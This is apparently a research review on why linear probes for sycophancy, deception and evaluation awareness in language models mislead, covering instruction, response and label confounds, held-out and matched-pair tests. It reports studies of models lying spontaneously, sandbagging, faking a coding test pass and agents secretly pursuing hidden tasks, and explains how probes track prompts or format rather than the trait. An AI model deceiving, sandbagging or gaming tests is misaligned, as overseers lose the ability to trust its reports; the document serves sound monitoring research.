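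The two sides can still differ in how the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil generated the replies deterministically, so the model could respond differently to the same question only if the objection changed. If one objection is "Are you certain about that?" and another appeals to an expert, a probe might learn to recognise the appeal. They used five wordings for each of four types of objection, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on one sentence.

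Small details of the prompt can also change how often a model gives in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that had reported a difference between objections placed before and after the model's answer. Most of that difference came from whether the objection named a specific answer for the model to adopt. The position of the output-format instruction also had an effect. If such details differ between the positive and negative examples, a probe can use them to tell the two apart.

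### Confounds in the instruction

When a probe's training examples come from opposing instructions, it can succeed by detecting which prompt the model received. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several published lie detectors were trained on data of this kind. Its own dataset pairs true answers from a helpful assistant with false ones from characters such as a flat-earther, so the system prompt alone perfectly predicts which answers are true. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that such roles also differ in style.

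Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the instruction and the behaviour agree. If half the examples have each instruction, then on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

With one pair of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the agreement between instruction and behaviour was about 0.785. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B followed their instructions every time, which leaves no examples to separate lying from being told to lie. Similarly, if a model flatters 95% of the time when asked to and 5% when asked not to, the agreement is 0.95, and a researcher needs about 500 examples to get 25 where instruction and behaviour differ.

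Like Zou and colleagues' honesty direction, a probe in one of Jayabahu's tests detected the instruction although no response was a lie. Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't mention the flag's value, and the probe's AUROC was still at least 0.989. It fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials with new wordings, although the probe also had less training data in that case.

The wording of the instruction also matters, as it did for Natarajan and colleagues. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He combined six phrases that announce a test with six that suggest ordinary use, and put them around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of phrases but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of phrases had a similarity of 0.37.

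The choice of phrases can change what researchers conclude about models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that changing only the phrase for ordinary use moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for each pair of phrases was similar in both halves of the test items. A sycophancy direction built from a single "flatter the user" prompt has the same problem.

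Compliance, or whether a response does what the instructions ask, is another confound. If a company's system prompt tells a sales assistant to stop customers from cancelling, a manipulative reply complies and a frank one doesn't. The relationship reverses when the prompt asks for honest advice. For sycophancy, *Pander Score* (2026) warns against confusing deference to a user's beliefs with ordinary task completion. A model that writes a speech defending the user's opinion may just be doing what the user asked.

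von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which compliance and truth conflict. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. They also built tests for response likelihood and for the private beliefs of a character the model plays, and every earlier probe they examined failed at least one of the three.

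### Confounds in the response

Even after a researcher balances the answer letters, a direction may work better for one letter than for the other. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced the letters in 40 datasets and found that many of the resulting directions steered the model more easily when the positive option had a particular letter. That letter varied between datasets. Jayabahu's changing code avoids a fixed link between a letter and its meaning, but doesn't rule out every shortcut based on letters.

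A probe may also track how likely the response is, since truth and likelihood often go together, as they did in Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words. Von Klinski and colleagues reversed this relationship by showing the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers and then several questions with wrong answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one. In a sycophancy dataset, a candid model may be unlikely to praise a weak essay effusively. If a probe trained on that model learned to detect unlikely responses instead of sycophancy, it would rank responses wrongly on a model that flatters readily, because praise is the likely response there.

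A contrastive direction can accidentally encode tone and length, as persona vectors can, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing to the list. If the sycophantic replies in a contrast set are warm and long and the candid ones are brief, the probe may measure warmth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't count politeness, warmth or appropriate empathy as sycophancy unless the model gives up its own judgement to support the user. A contrast set that follows this definition needs warm replies that correct the user and curt ones that give in. A contrast set for manipulation needs honest emotional replies, such as sincere condolences, as well as replies that exploit guilt or fear.

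Vennemeyer and colleagues included controls of this kind for praise. Their negative examples include "perfectly adequate", which sounds like a compliment but is lukewarm, and their positive examples include "terribly effective", which is high praise despite the word "terribly". Wording seems to matter more in some models than in others. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a probe predicted sycophancy better than a text classifier did on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text classifier did better on Falcon-H1R.

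Format can also inflate a benchmark score. In the benchmark Noël examined, the positives are artificial multiple-choice questions and the negatives are real user requests. He found that a direction with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

### Confounds in the label

Sometimes the label includes behaviour other than the trait. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty, describes an earlier definition that counted any change from the initial answer as sycophancy. But a model may change its answer because it was only guessing, so a probe trained with that definition could learn to detect uncertainty instead. In haliseker's study, models gave in most on dilemmas where their answers had been inconsistent before the user expressed an opinion, and rarely changed answers they had given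 consistently.

Researchers usually deal with this by keeping only questions the model can answer without pressure. Vennemeyer and colleagues keep questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and Aamir and Bin Adil keep those it answers correctly the first time. A single correct answer could still be a lucky guess. For their lie detectors, von Klinski and colleagues took five random samples of the model's answer and required all five to be consistent and correct. A model may also have a good reason to change its answer. *Pander Score* gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, which isn't sycophancy because the diagnosis is new evidence. Its prompts therefore avoid giving the model new evidence about the question.

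The most direct confound for sycophancy is agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues classify replies by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. For the question 18 − 12, this gives four cases:

| User claims | Model answers | Agrees | Wrong | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | No | No | No |
| 6 | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | 5 | No | Yes | No |

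If the users in a contrast set only make false claims, the set contains just the first two rows, where agreement, error and sycophancy have identical labels. Adding users who are right, as in the third row, separates sycophancy from agreement. Wrong answers would still occur only in sycophantic replies, so the fourth row is needed to separate sycophancy from error. That row may be hard to fill with on-policy responses, since a model that can answer correctly is unlikely to contradict a user who is right.

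*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. In one of Vennemeyer and colleagues' models, directions from the early layers mainly separated agreement from disagreement, and only later layers distinguished sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. A manipulation probe may similarly detect persuasion. If all the manipulative examples try to change the user's mind and all the non-manipulative ones are neutral, the probe may flag a reply that honestly urges someone with chest pain to see a doctor.

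## What does a test on unseen examples show?

A held-out test scores a probe on examples that the researcher kept out of its training. It can rule out an explanation for the probe's success only if that explanation fails on the new examples. If a sycophancy probe really detects warm wording, for instance, new replies with the same warm wording will give it the same high score. Researchers can withhold anything from a few random examples to a whole way of producing the trait:

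| Withheld from training | What a good score rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | The direction only fits noise in its training examples | Near-copies of the test examples in the training data |
| Whole questions | The probe recognises particular questions | Wording that recurs across questions |
| Phrasings | The probe recognises particular words | Anything all the phrasings share, such as warmth |
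| Writing styles | The probe depends on the training examples' style | The instruction behind each response |
| Datasets or domains | The probe depends on one dataset's peculiarities | Cues that several datasets share |
| Ways of eliciting the trait | The probe only detects the original instruction or incentive | Anything that accompanies the trait in both settings |

### Random examples

A difference-in-means direction fits its own training examples to some degree even when their labels are meaningless, because each example is part of one of the two averages that define the direction. With 26 positive and 26 negative examples, each positive's score includes 1/26 of its dot product with itself, which is never negative, and each negative's score includes minus 1/26 of its dot product with itself. This raises the positives' scores and lowers the negatives' scores.

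The effect grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose 52 activations are noise, with 1,536 independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1, and someone labels half of them positive at random. Each activation's dot product with itself is about 1,536. Dividing this by the 26 activations in its group gives about 59, which is added to the activation's score if it was labelled positive and subtracted if it wasn't. The other activations add random variation with a standard deviation of about 11. The two groups' scores hardly overlap, so the AUROC is practically 1. New activations aren't part of either average, so their AUROC is about 0.5.

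Logistic regression can generally fit any set of labels exactly, even random ones, when there are at least as many coordinates as examples. This is because giving each example a chosen score means solving one equation per example, with one unknown per coordinate.

In real activations, the coordinates vary together, so there are fewer independent directions and less overfitting. With k equally important independent directions and m randomly labelled examples in each class, the AUROC on the training examples is roughly:

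Φ(√(k/m))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The AUROC falls towards 0.5 as m grows.

A test on randomly withheld examples exposes this overfitting if those examples differ enough from the training examples. If the dataset contains near-copies, a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. With this overlap, called leakage, the probe can score well just because the test examples resemble the ones it was trained on.

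### Whole questions: the capitulation study

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) shows how much difference these precautions make. Aamir and Bin Adil asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to the answers with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes and Llama in 43.1%.

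A judge model sorted the second answers into flips (a new, wrong answer), holds (the original answer) and abandonments (no clear answer). Searching each reply for the correct answer underestimated the flip rate by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, Mars.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer. They computed the direction from the differences between flips and holds within each question, as in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*.

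In a pilot with 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions, the direction for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.814 on its own training examples. The score was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which is itself suspicious, since a real signal would probably be stronger at some layers than at others. Aamir and Bin Adil then applied four checks:

- Question-level cross-validation: they left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the others, and scored the episodes of the missing question. Leaving out single episodes would have caused leakage, because episodes of the same question share most of their text.
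- A shuffled-label null: they shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. This gives the scores that the method produces from meaningless labels.
- A positive control: they used the same procedure to separate prompts that contained an objection from prompts that didn't.
- A preset bar: before the test, they decided that a usable direction must have a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.70 and exceed the mean of the shuffled scores by two standard deviations.

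| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the training examples | 0.814 in the pilot, 0.623 with all the data | 0.708 |
| Best cross-validated score | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Mean with shuffled labels | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Shuffled mean plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed the test. Llama's score was within the range for shuffled labels, and Qwen's, at 0.582, was barely above it. Even that small margin is doubtful because Qwen's score comes from the best of 28 layers. The shuffled scores average almost exactly 0.5, which suggests that the researchers didn't also pick the best layer for each shuffle.

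Overfitting alone can explain the high scores on the training examples. As the Qwen data grew from 52 to 355 episodes, the training AUROC at the selected layer fell from 0.79 to 0.62. The formula above gives the same two values for random labels and 17 independent directions.

The small cross-validated scores may also reflect the type of objection rather than capitulation. Episodes of one question differed only in the objection and the model's response to it, and some objections produced flips more often than others. In the half of the Qwen data used to find the direction, simple doubt produced a flip 51% of the time and the emotional appeal 34%. Ranking the episodes only by type of objection, from the most to the least successful, would give an AUROC of about 0.57 for Qwen and 0.56 for Llama. A probe that detected only the type of objection could therefore do about as well as the actual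 probes. Question-level cross-validation can't rule this out because the same four objections appear in the training and test questions. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule it out either, because it also breaks the link between objection and outcome.

### What a null result can show

Aamir and Bin Adil tested two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using one trivia dataset, one way of finding a direction, and one token position, so they don't conclude that sycophancy has no internal representation. Larger models may differ, which they examine in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*. The signal might also lie in attention heads or appear only once the model starts its second answer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that, for spontaneous deception, a probe can do poorly at the last prompt token and well on the response.

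The positive control shows that the procedure works on an easy distinction. Prompts with an objection are longer and have an extra turn, and these differences probably explain much of the control's result in the first two layers, where it was strongest. A perfect score on this task doesn't show that the procedure would find a faint signal. The shuffled labels are more informative about sensitivity. Aamir and Bin Adil calculate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been comfortably above the range for shuffled labels, so the procedure should have detected a moderate signal in their data.

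A small dataset can also keep a probe from finding a signal that exists. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. One type of probe, trained on true and false statements, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their formula predicts an AUROC of 0.54 with 355 labels and 0.86 with unlimited labels. This type of probe uses every layer and token, and Wu and Wei found that simpler last-token probes approach their best performance with fewer labels, so the gap may be smaller for a probe like Aamir and Bin Adil's. Even so, a score near chance from a few hundred examples might improve with more data.

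### Phrasings

Withholding whole phrasings from training tests whether a probe relies on particular words. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The opening sentence conveys which they want, and the rest of the message is identical in both versions. Each intent had eight phrasings. Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, holding out each pair in turn.

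A classifier that only counted words had an accuracy of 0.48 on the unseen phrasings, which is about chance. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations had an accuracy of 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24, compared with at most 0.61 for shuffled labels at the layers Kwon lists. Kwon also built a version in which the wording deliberately revealed the intent, and the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6. A perfect score from the earliest layers can therefore indicate that a probe relies on the wording.

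A probe can pass this test by detecting something other than intent that all the phrasings of one intent share. In Kwon's first version, people who wanted criticism gave an explicit instruction, such as "be blunt", and people who wanted praise didn't. When both kinds of message contained a request, the probes' accuracy was still 0.90 to 1.00 across four models, although counting words now reached 0.69. To check whether the probes were detecting warmth, Kwon wrote further messages that only implied the intent, trained probes on the warm ones and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, so warmth probably contributed to the Llama probe's performance.

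### Writing styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes still worked when the model changed its style. The training data came from Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, which answered factual questions under a system prompt that called for either honest or false answers. On new examples of the same kind, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size. Kumar then told the models to write in eight styles, including pirate, child, robot and formal academic. The mean AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.759, with the lowest score for the largest model.

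Kumar retrained the probes on data that included four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the original failure.

For the 27-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from a different change. The retrained probe used layer 34, whereas the original used layer 27:

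| Probe on the 27-billion-parameter model | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Trained without added styles, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained without added styles, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained with four added styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the difference between the first two rows to the change of layer. If that is right, this change accounts for almost nine-tenths of the improvement, and varied training accounts for the rest. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on the original style, so testing only on that style would not have shown which one would fail on others.

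A probe that works across styles may still be detecting the system prompt. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. In the two models Kumar checked, the probe separated these examples from honest answers as well as it separated actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 in every case. Kumar considers this evidence that the probe detects the type of prompt, although it could also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out.

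### Datasets and domains

Researchers often combine several datasets to make a probe more general, but the dataset an example comes from can then reveal its label. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports results for probes trained on 29 datasets to detect the intent behind a prompt. The best AUROC was 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation, but the best mean AUROC was 0.918 when the researchers withheld one dataset at a time. They could compute AUROC for only seven of the withheld datasets, which implies that each of the other 22 contained only positives or only negatives, so recognising the dataset would be enough to know the label.

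*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests for such shortcuts by comparing each feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets with its weight when one dataset is left out. If the weight shrinks sharply or changes sign, the feature's usefulness depended on that dataset. An example is email formatting, which can reveal that a text comes from the Enron collection.

A similar problem can arise within a single study if the trait is more common in some conditions than in others. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a test in which Gemma-2-2B, after seven failed attempts at a coding task, could fake a pass. The 17 conditions differed in how the model could cheat and in the emotion vectors added to its activations. A probe on the last prompt token predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 in five-fold cross-validation, but when tested on a condition withheld from training, it scored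 0.49 to 0.52 at every layer tested. According to the post, the probe had learned to recognise the conditions and how often the model cheated in each. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected as written with a language model. Two judge models also agreed only moderately on which responses were cheating. But the explanation is plausible, since haliseker's sycophancy probe predicted changes of answer little better than the identity of the dilemma did.

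A probe can fail on a new domain even if the model has a representation that works across domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B when the training and test examples came from the same domain. A probe trained on one type of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28, well below chance, on five other types of true and false statement. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. For sycophancy, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transferred well within each of two groups of datasets but poorly between them.

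Success on one new dataset isn't enough to show that a direction transfers well, either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested a contrastive direction for evaluation awareness on four benchmarks. The direction scored 0.931 on one of them, but its median score was 0.485.

### From instructed to spontaneous deception

The most demanding of these tests changes what leads the model to show the trait. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an audit in which probes are trained on lies the model was told to tell, then tested on other lies, such as falsely claiming not to know the answer to a question when the user has stated a harmful intention.

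Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported strong transfer of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. A probe that only detected the instruction to deceive would have failed there. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 for their probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

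The result doesn't carry over to every model and training set. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction to detect it.

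Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction in the same role-play data. They divided the activations into 100 principal components and searched for a small set that transferred well. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the target datasets, so these scores show that a transferable direction existed but don't show that anyone could have found it without those labels. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of the role-play data alone, the AUROC was 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

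Transfer can also be better in one direction than in the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares the two settings in Llama-3.1-70B:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

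Spontaneous deception is harder to detect even for a probe trained on it, so the fair comparison for a probe trained on instructed deception is with that probe's score. Training on the other setting lowers the score by 0.063 when the test is on spontaneous deception and by only 0.001 when it is on instructed deception. The 0.918 also comes from the best combination of token positions.

The gap was much wider when a classifier had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. When trained on instructed deception, it correctly labelled 99.5% of honest responses in the spontaneous setting but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. One trained on spontaneous deception correctly labelled at least 92% of each type of response in the instructed setting.

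The paper suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed deception. The difference could also come from the labels. The instructed examples took their labels from the instruction, which a probe can learn to recognise, while a judge model read and labelled the spontaneous examples. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one model. The weaker transfer, from instructed to spontaneous deception, is the important one for monitoring, because most deception datasets use instructions and a deployed model may deceive without any.

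More varied training data may narrow this gap. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations from 28 families of examples, balanced so that half contained a false statement by the assistant. They also controlled for length and number of messages. In the families with on-policy responses, they included text the model hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't rely on the source of the text. They then tested the probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task alongside the one the user had requested. The best AUROC was 0.987, and scores improved as the researchers added training data.

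The agents with a secret task had received an instruction to pursue it, so the probe could have been detecting only that instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the steps these agents took before starting the secret task as negatives. A probe that only detected the instruction would have flagged those steps too, so this explanation is less likely.

### Confounds shared by the training and test data

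A held-out test can reveal that a probe detects a confound only if the new examples break the link between the confound and the label. Suppose 90% of sycophantic replies and 10% of candid ones are warm. A probe that detects only warmth then has an AUROC of 0.90. If those percentages are the same for new questions, phrasings and datasets, the AUROC stays at 0.90 on all of them. It falls to 0.5 only when warmth is equally common in both classes.

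*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes for evaluation awareness relied on the layout of benchmark questions, even after the researchers matched the length of the prompts. Testing the probes on another benchmark with the same layout would not have exposed this. They became insensitive to layout only when the training data included examples of both layouts in each class. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found a similar problem in question answering, where the datasets used to test generalisation largely shared their shortcuts with the training data.

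In most sycophancy datasets, the user makes the false claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same false claims to other sources and found that four frontier models adopted them too, more often when the source seemed credible. A sycophancy probe might therefore detect that the model is adopting a claim from its prompt, whoever made it. New questions, styles and topics can't test this as long as the user always makes the claim. The test set also needs examples in which the model adopts the same claim from a textbook or a search result.

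## What can a matched-pair test show?

A matched pair is two examples that are alike in everything the designer could control except the trait. Matching deliberately removes confounds that may remain in the new examples of a held-out test. For example, a probe that detects only warmth can't distinguish a warm reply that gives in to the user from an equally warm one that corrects them.

### What to hold fixed

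One matched-pair design keeps the context the same and changes only the assistant's reply. In a pair from Vennemeyer and colleagues' data that Bajwa and Poesio use, both examples begin with a user who introduces himself as a geography professor and makes a false claim. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations are identical until the replies diverge, and nothing in the prompt can separate the two examples. Bajwa and Poesio score only the reply's tokens, because a probe applied to the claim's tokens could succeed by detecting that the claim is false. The replies still differ in wording, so any property of the wording, such as agreement or length, could produce the score.

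Another design keeps the answer the same and changes the context. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with the opposing-instruction recipe to make the "instructed pairs" in their deception data. Because both halves of a pair have the same answer, its wording can't explain a difference in score, though the instruction can. Jayabahu found that probes trained on such pairs didn't consistently rank actual lies above honest answers in the game with allies and rivals.

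Some pairs match less closely than the term suggests. Bajwa and Poesio describe their high-stakes conversations as matched by situation but not by text. The two versions differ in wording and length, so a probe could still separate them by vocabulary.

A crossed design varies the trait and a confound independently, which requires examples of all four combinations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crosses the purpose of a prompt (testing a model or getting help from it) with its format (a rigid benchmark template or free text). To fill the two missing combinations, the study had a language model rewrite real user requests in benchmark format, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark as free-text tests.

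The study trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as positives and ordinary user requests as negatives, and another on all four combinations. This is how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

| Prompt | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Request for help, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
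| Request for help, free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A crossed design lets a researcher estimate each effect separately. The effect of purpose is the difference between tests and requests for help, averaged over the two formats:

effect of purpose = ½ × [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] = 2.15 percentage points

The same calculation for format gives ½ × [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] = 96.65 points. The usual probe therefore responded almost entirely to format. For the probe trained on all four combinations, the effect of purpose is 95.65 points and the effect of format is 2.85 points.

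The rewriting process introduced its own confound. The language model sometimes added an answer to the request it was rewriting, and this extra text hid part of the effect of format. Before these answers were removed, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

The second probe's success doesn't show that it detects purpose. All the requests for help came from one collection of user conversations, and all the tests came from other datasets, so a probe that detected the source would get the same result. The design separates purpose only from format, because it varies no other confound independently of purpose.

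### Scoring within pairs

The simplest statistic for matched pairs is the share of pairs in which the positive example scores above its partner. If the probe's score is unrelated to the trait, each pair is like a fair coin toss. The chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, and the chance of 40 or fewer is the same, so 60 correct pairs out of 100 give a two-sided exact p-value of about 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. With 61 correct pairs, the p-value is 0.035.

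A hundred pairs are too few to detect a weak effect reliably. If a probe's true accuracy is 60%, it will get the 61 pairs right that significance requires in a little under half of such tests. Raising the chance of a significant result to 80% takes about 200 pairs. These calculations assume the pairs are independent. If the 100 pairs are 20 questions in five paraphrases each, and the paraphrases always agree, the test has only 20 independent results. Getting 12 of those 20 right gives a p-value of 0.50.

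Within-pair scoring can give a much better result than AUROC, because AUROC compares each positive with every negative and not just with its partner. Suppose three pairs have these scores:

| Pair | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |

The positive example scores higher than the negative in every pair, but the AUROC is only 0.67 because positives score higher in only six of the nine positive-negative comparisons. No single threshold classifies more than four of the six examples correctly. The topic of each pair affects the score more than the trait does. A within-pair score of 100% is evidence that the probe responds to whatever differs inside the pairs. It doesn't show that the probe would work as a monitor, which has to score each conversation without a matched partner.

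Researchers can also use matched pairs as a control by scoring the two sentences before they diverge. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". At the word before the error, the sentences are still identical, so a probe for grammaticality has nothing to detect. Its accuracy at that word stayed within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels. All 25 models tested showed a signal from the error onwards.

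An ungrammatical sentence is usually also less likely than its partner, so matching left likelihood as a confound. The study therefore also trained probes on unusually likely ungrammatical sentences and unusually unlikely grammatical ones. A probe that detected likelihood would have learned to label likely sentences ungrammatical, and would have failed on ordinary sentences. No model's mean accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points, so likelihood explains little of the result.

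### Putting both answers under the same prompt

A probe can separate lies from true answers perfectly without detecting truth at all. Suppose a lie probe adds 3 to the score when the system prompt assigns a persona, such as a flat-earther, and 1 when the answer breaks the prompt's instruction. Whether the answer is true has no effect. The lies come from the persona, and the true answers come from an ordinary assistant:

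| Where the answers appear | Lies score | True answers score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each under its own prompt | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both under the persona prompt | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Both under the assistant prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When each answer comes after its own prompt, neither breaks an instruction, and the persona prompt alone separates them. When both come after the persona prompt, it no longer separates them and the true answer breaks character, so the order of their scores reverses. When both come after the assistant prompt, the lie is out of place and the AUROC returns to 1.

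Von Klinski and colleagues ran this comparison on real probes. Their dataset has 15 personas: five from real life (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a British wizard from the Harry Potter books) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). The system prompts describe the persona but don't tell the model what to answer. For example, a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" has to say whether the Earth orbits the Sun once a year. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and clearly wrongly as the persona.

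In the shared-persona test, both responses to a question appear as prefilled text under the same persona's system prompt, so the prompt no longer indicates which one is true. The researchers calculate an AUROC for each of the 15 personas and average them.

They say they tested eight earlier probes, although their results list nine, probably because two of the nine are versions of the same probe, one trained on bare factual statements and the other on the same statements in a chat format. Most of the others use recipes described earlier, but the probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie in the last message?" The DolusChat probe, from Cundy and Gleave (2025), was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same system prompt and user message.

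These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and for the one that von Klinski and colleagues built themselves:

| Probe | Own prompts | Both under persona | Both under assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Opposing instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Role-played deception (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
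| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

As in the example, the scores of the "Did you lie?" probe and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe fell steeply under the persona prompt and recovered under the assistant prompt. The three probes missing from the table already did poorly under the original prompts. The two built from a single yes-or-no pair scored 0.549 and 0.196, and the one trained on bare statements scored 0.628.

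The two earlier probes that barely changed, DolusChat and the one for statements in chat format, were both trained on data in which the prompt didn't reveal the label. The two that fell below chance were trained on system prompts that asked for honesty or deception. This fits the idea that a probe learns to rely on the prompt when the prompt predicts the label, but the results on the Gemma models fit it less well. On Gemma 4, the probe for statements in chat format fell from 0.672 to 0.215. On Gemma 3, Zou and colleagues' probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201, much further than on Llama. Among the earlier probes, only DolusChat stayed above 0.88 in both conditions on all three models.

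### Testing one confound at a time

The shared-persona test makes the prompt useless as a clue, but it also makes the true answer less likely and less compliant with the prompt than the false one. A low score therefore doesn't show which of these the probe relied on. Von Klinski and colleagues built their three smaller tests, for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, to separate them. In each test, one confound favours the false answer, so a probe that follows that confound ranks the false answer above the true one.

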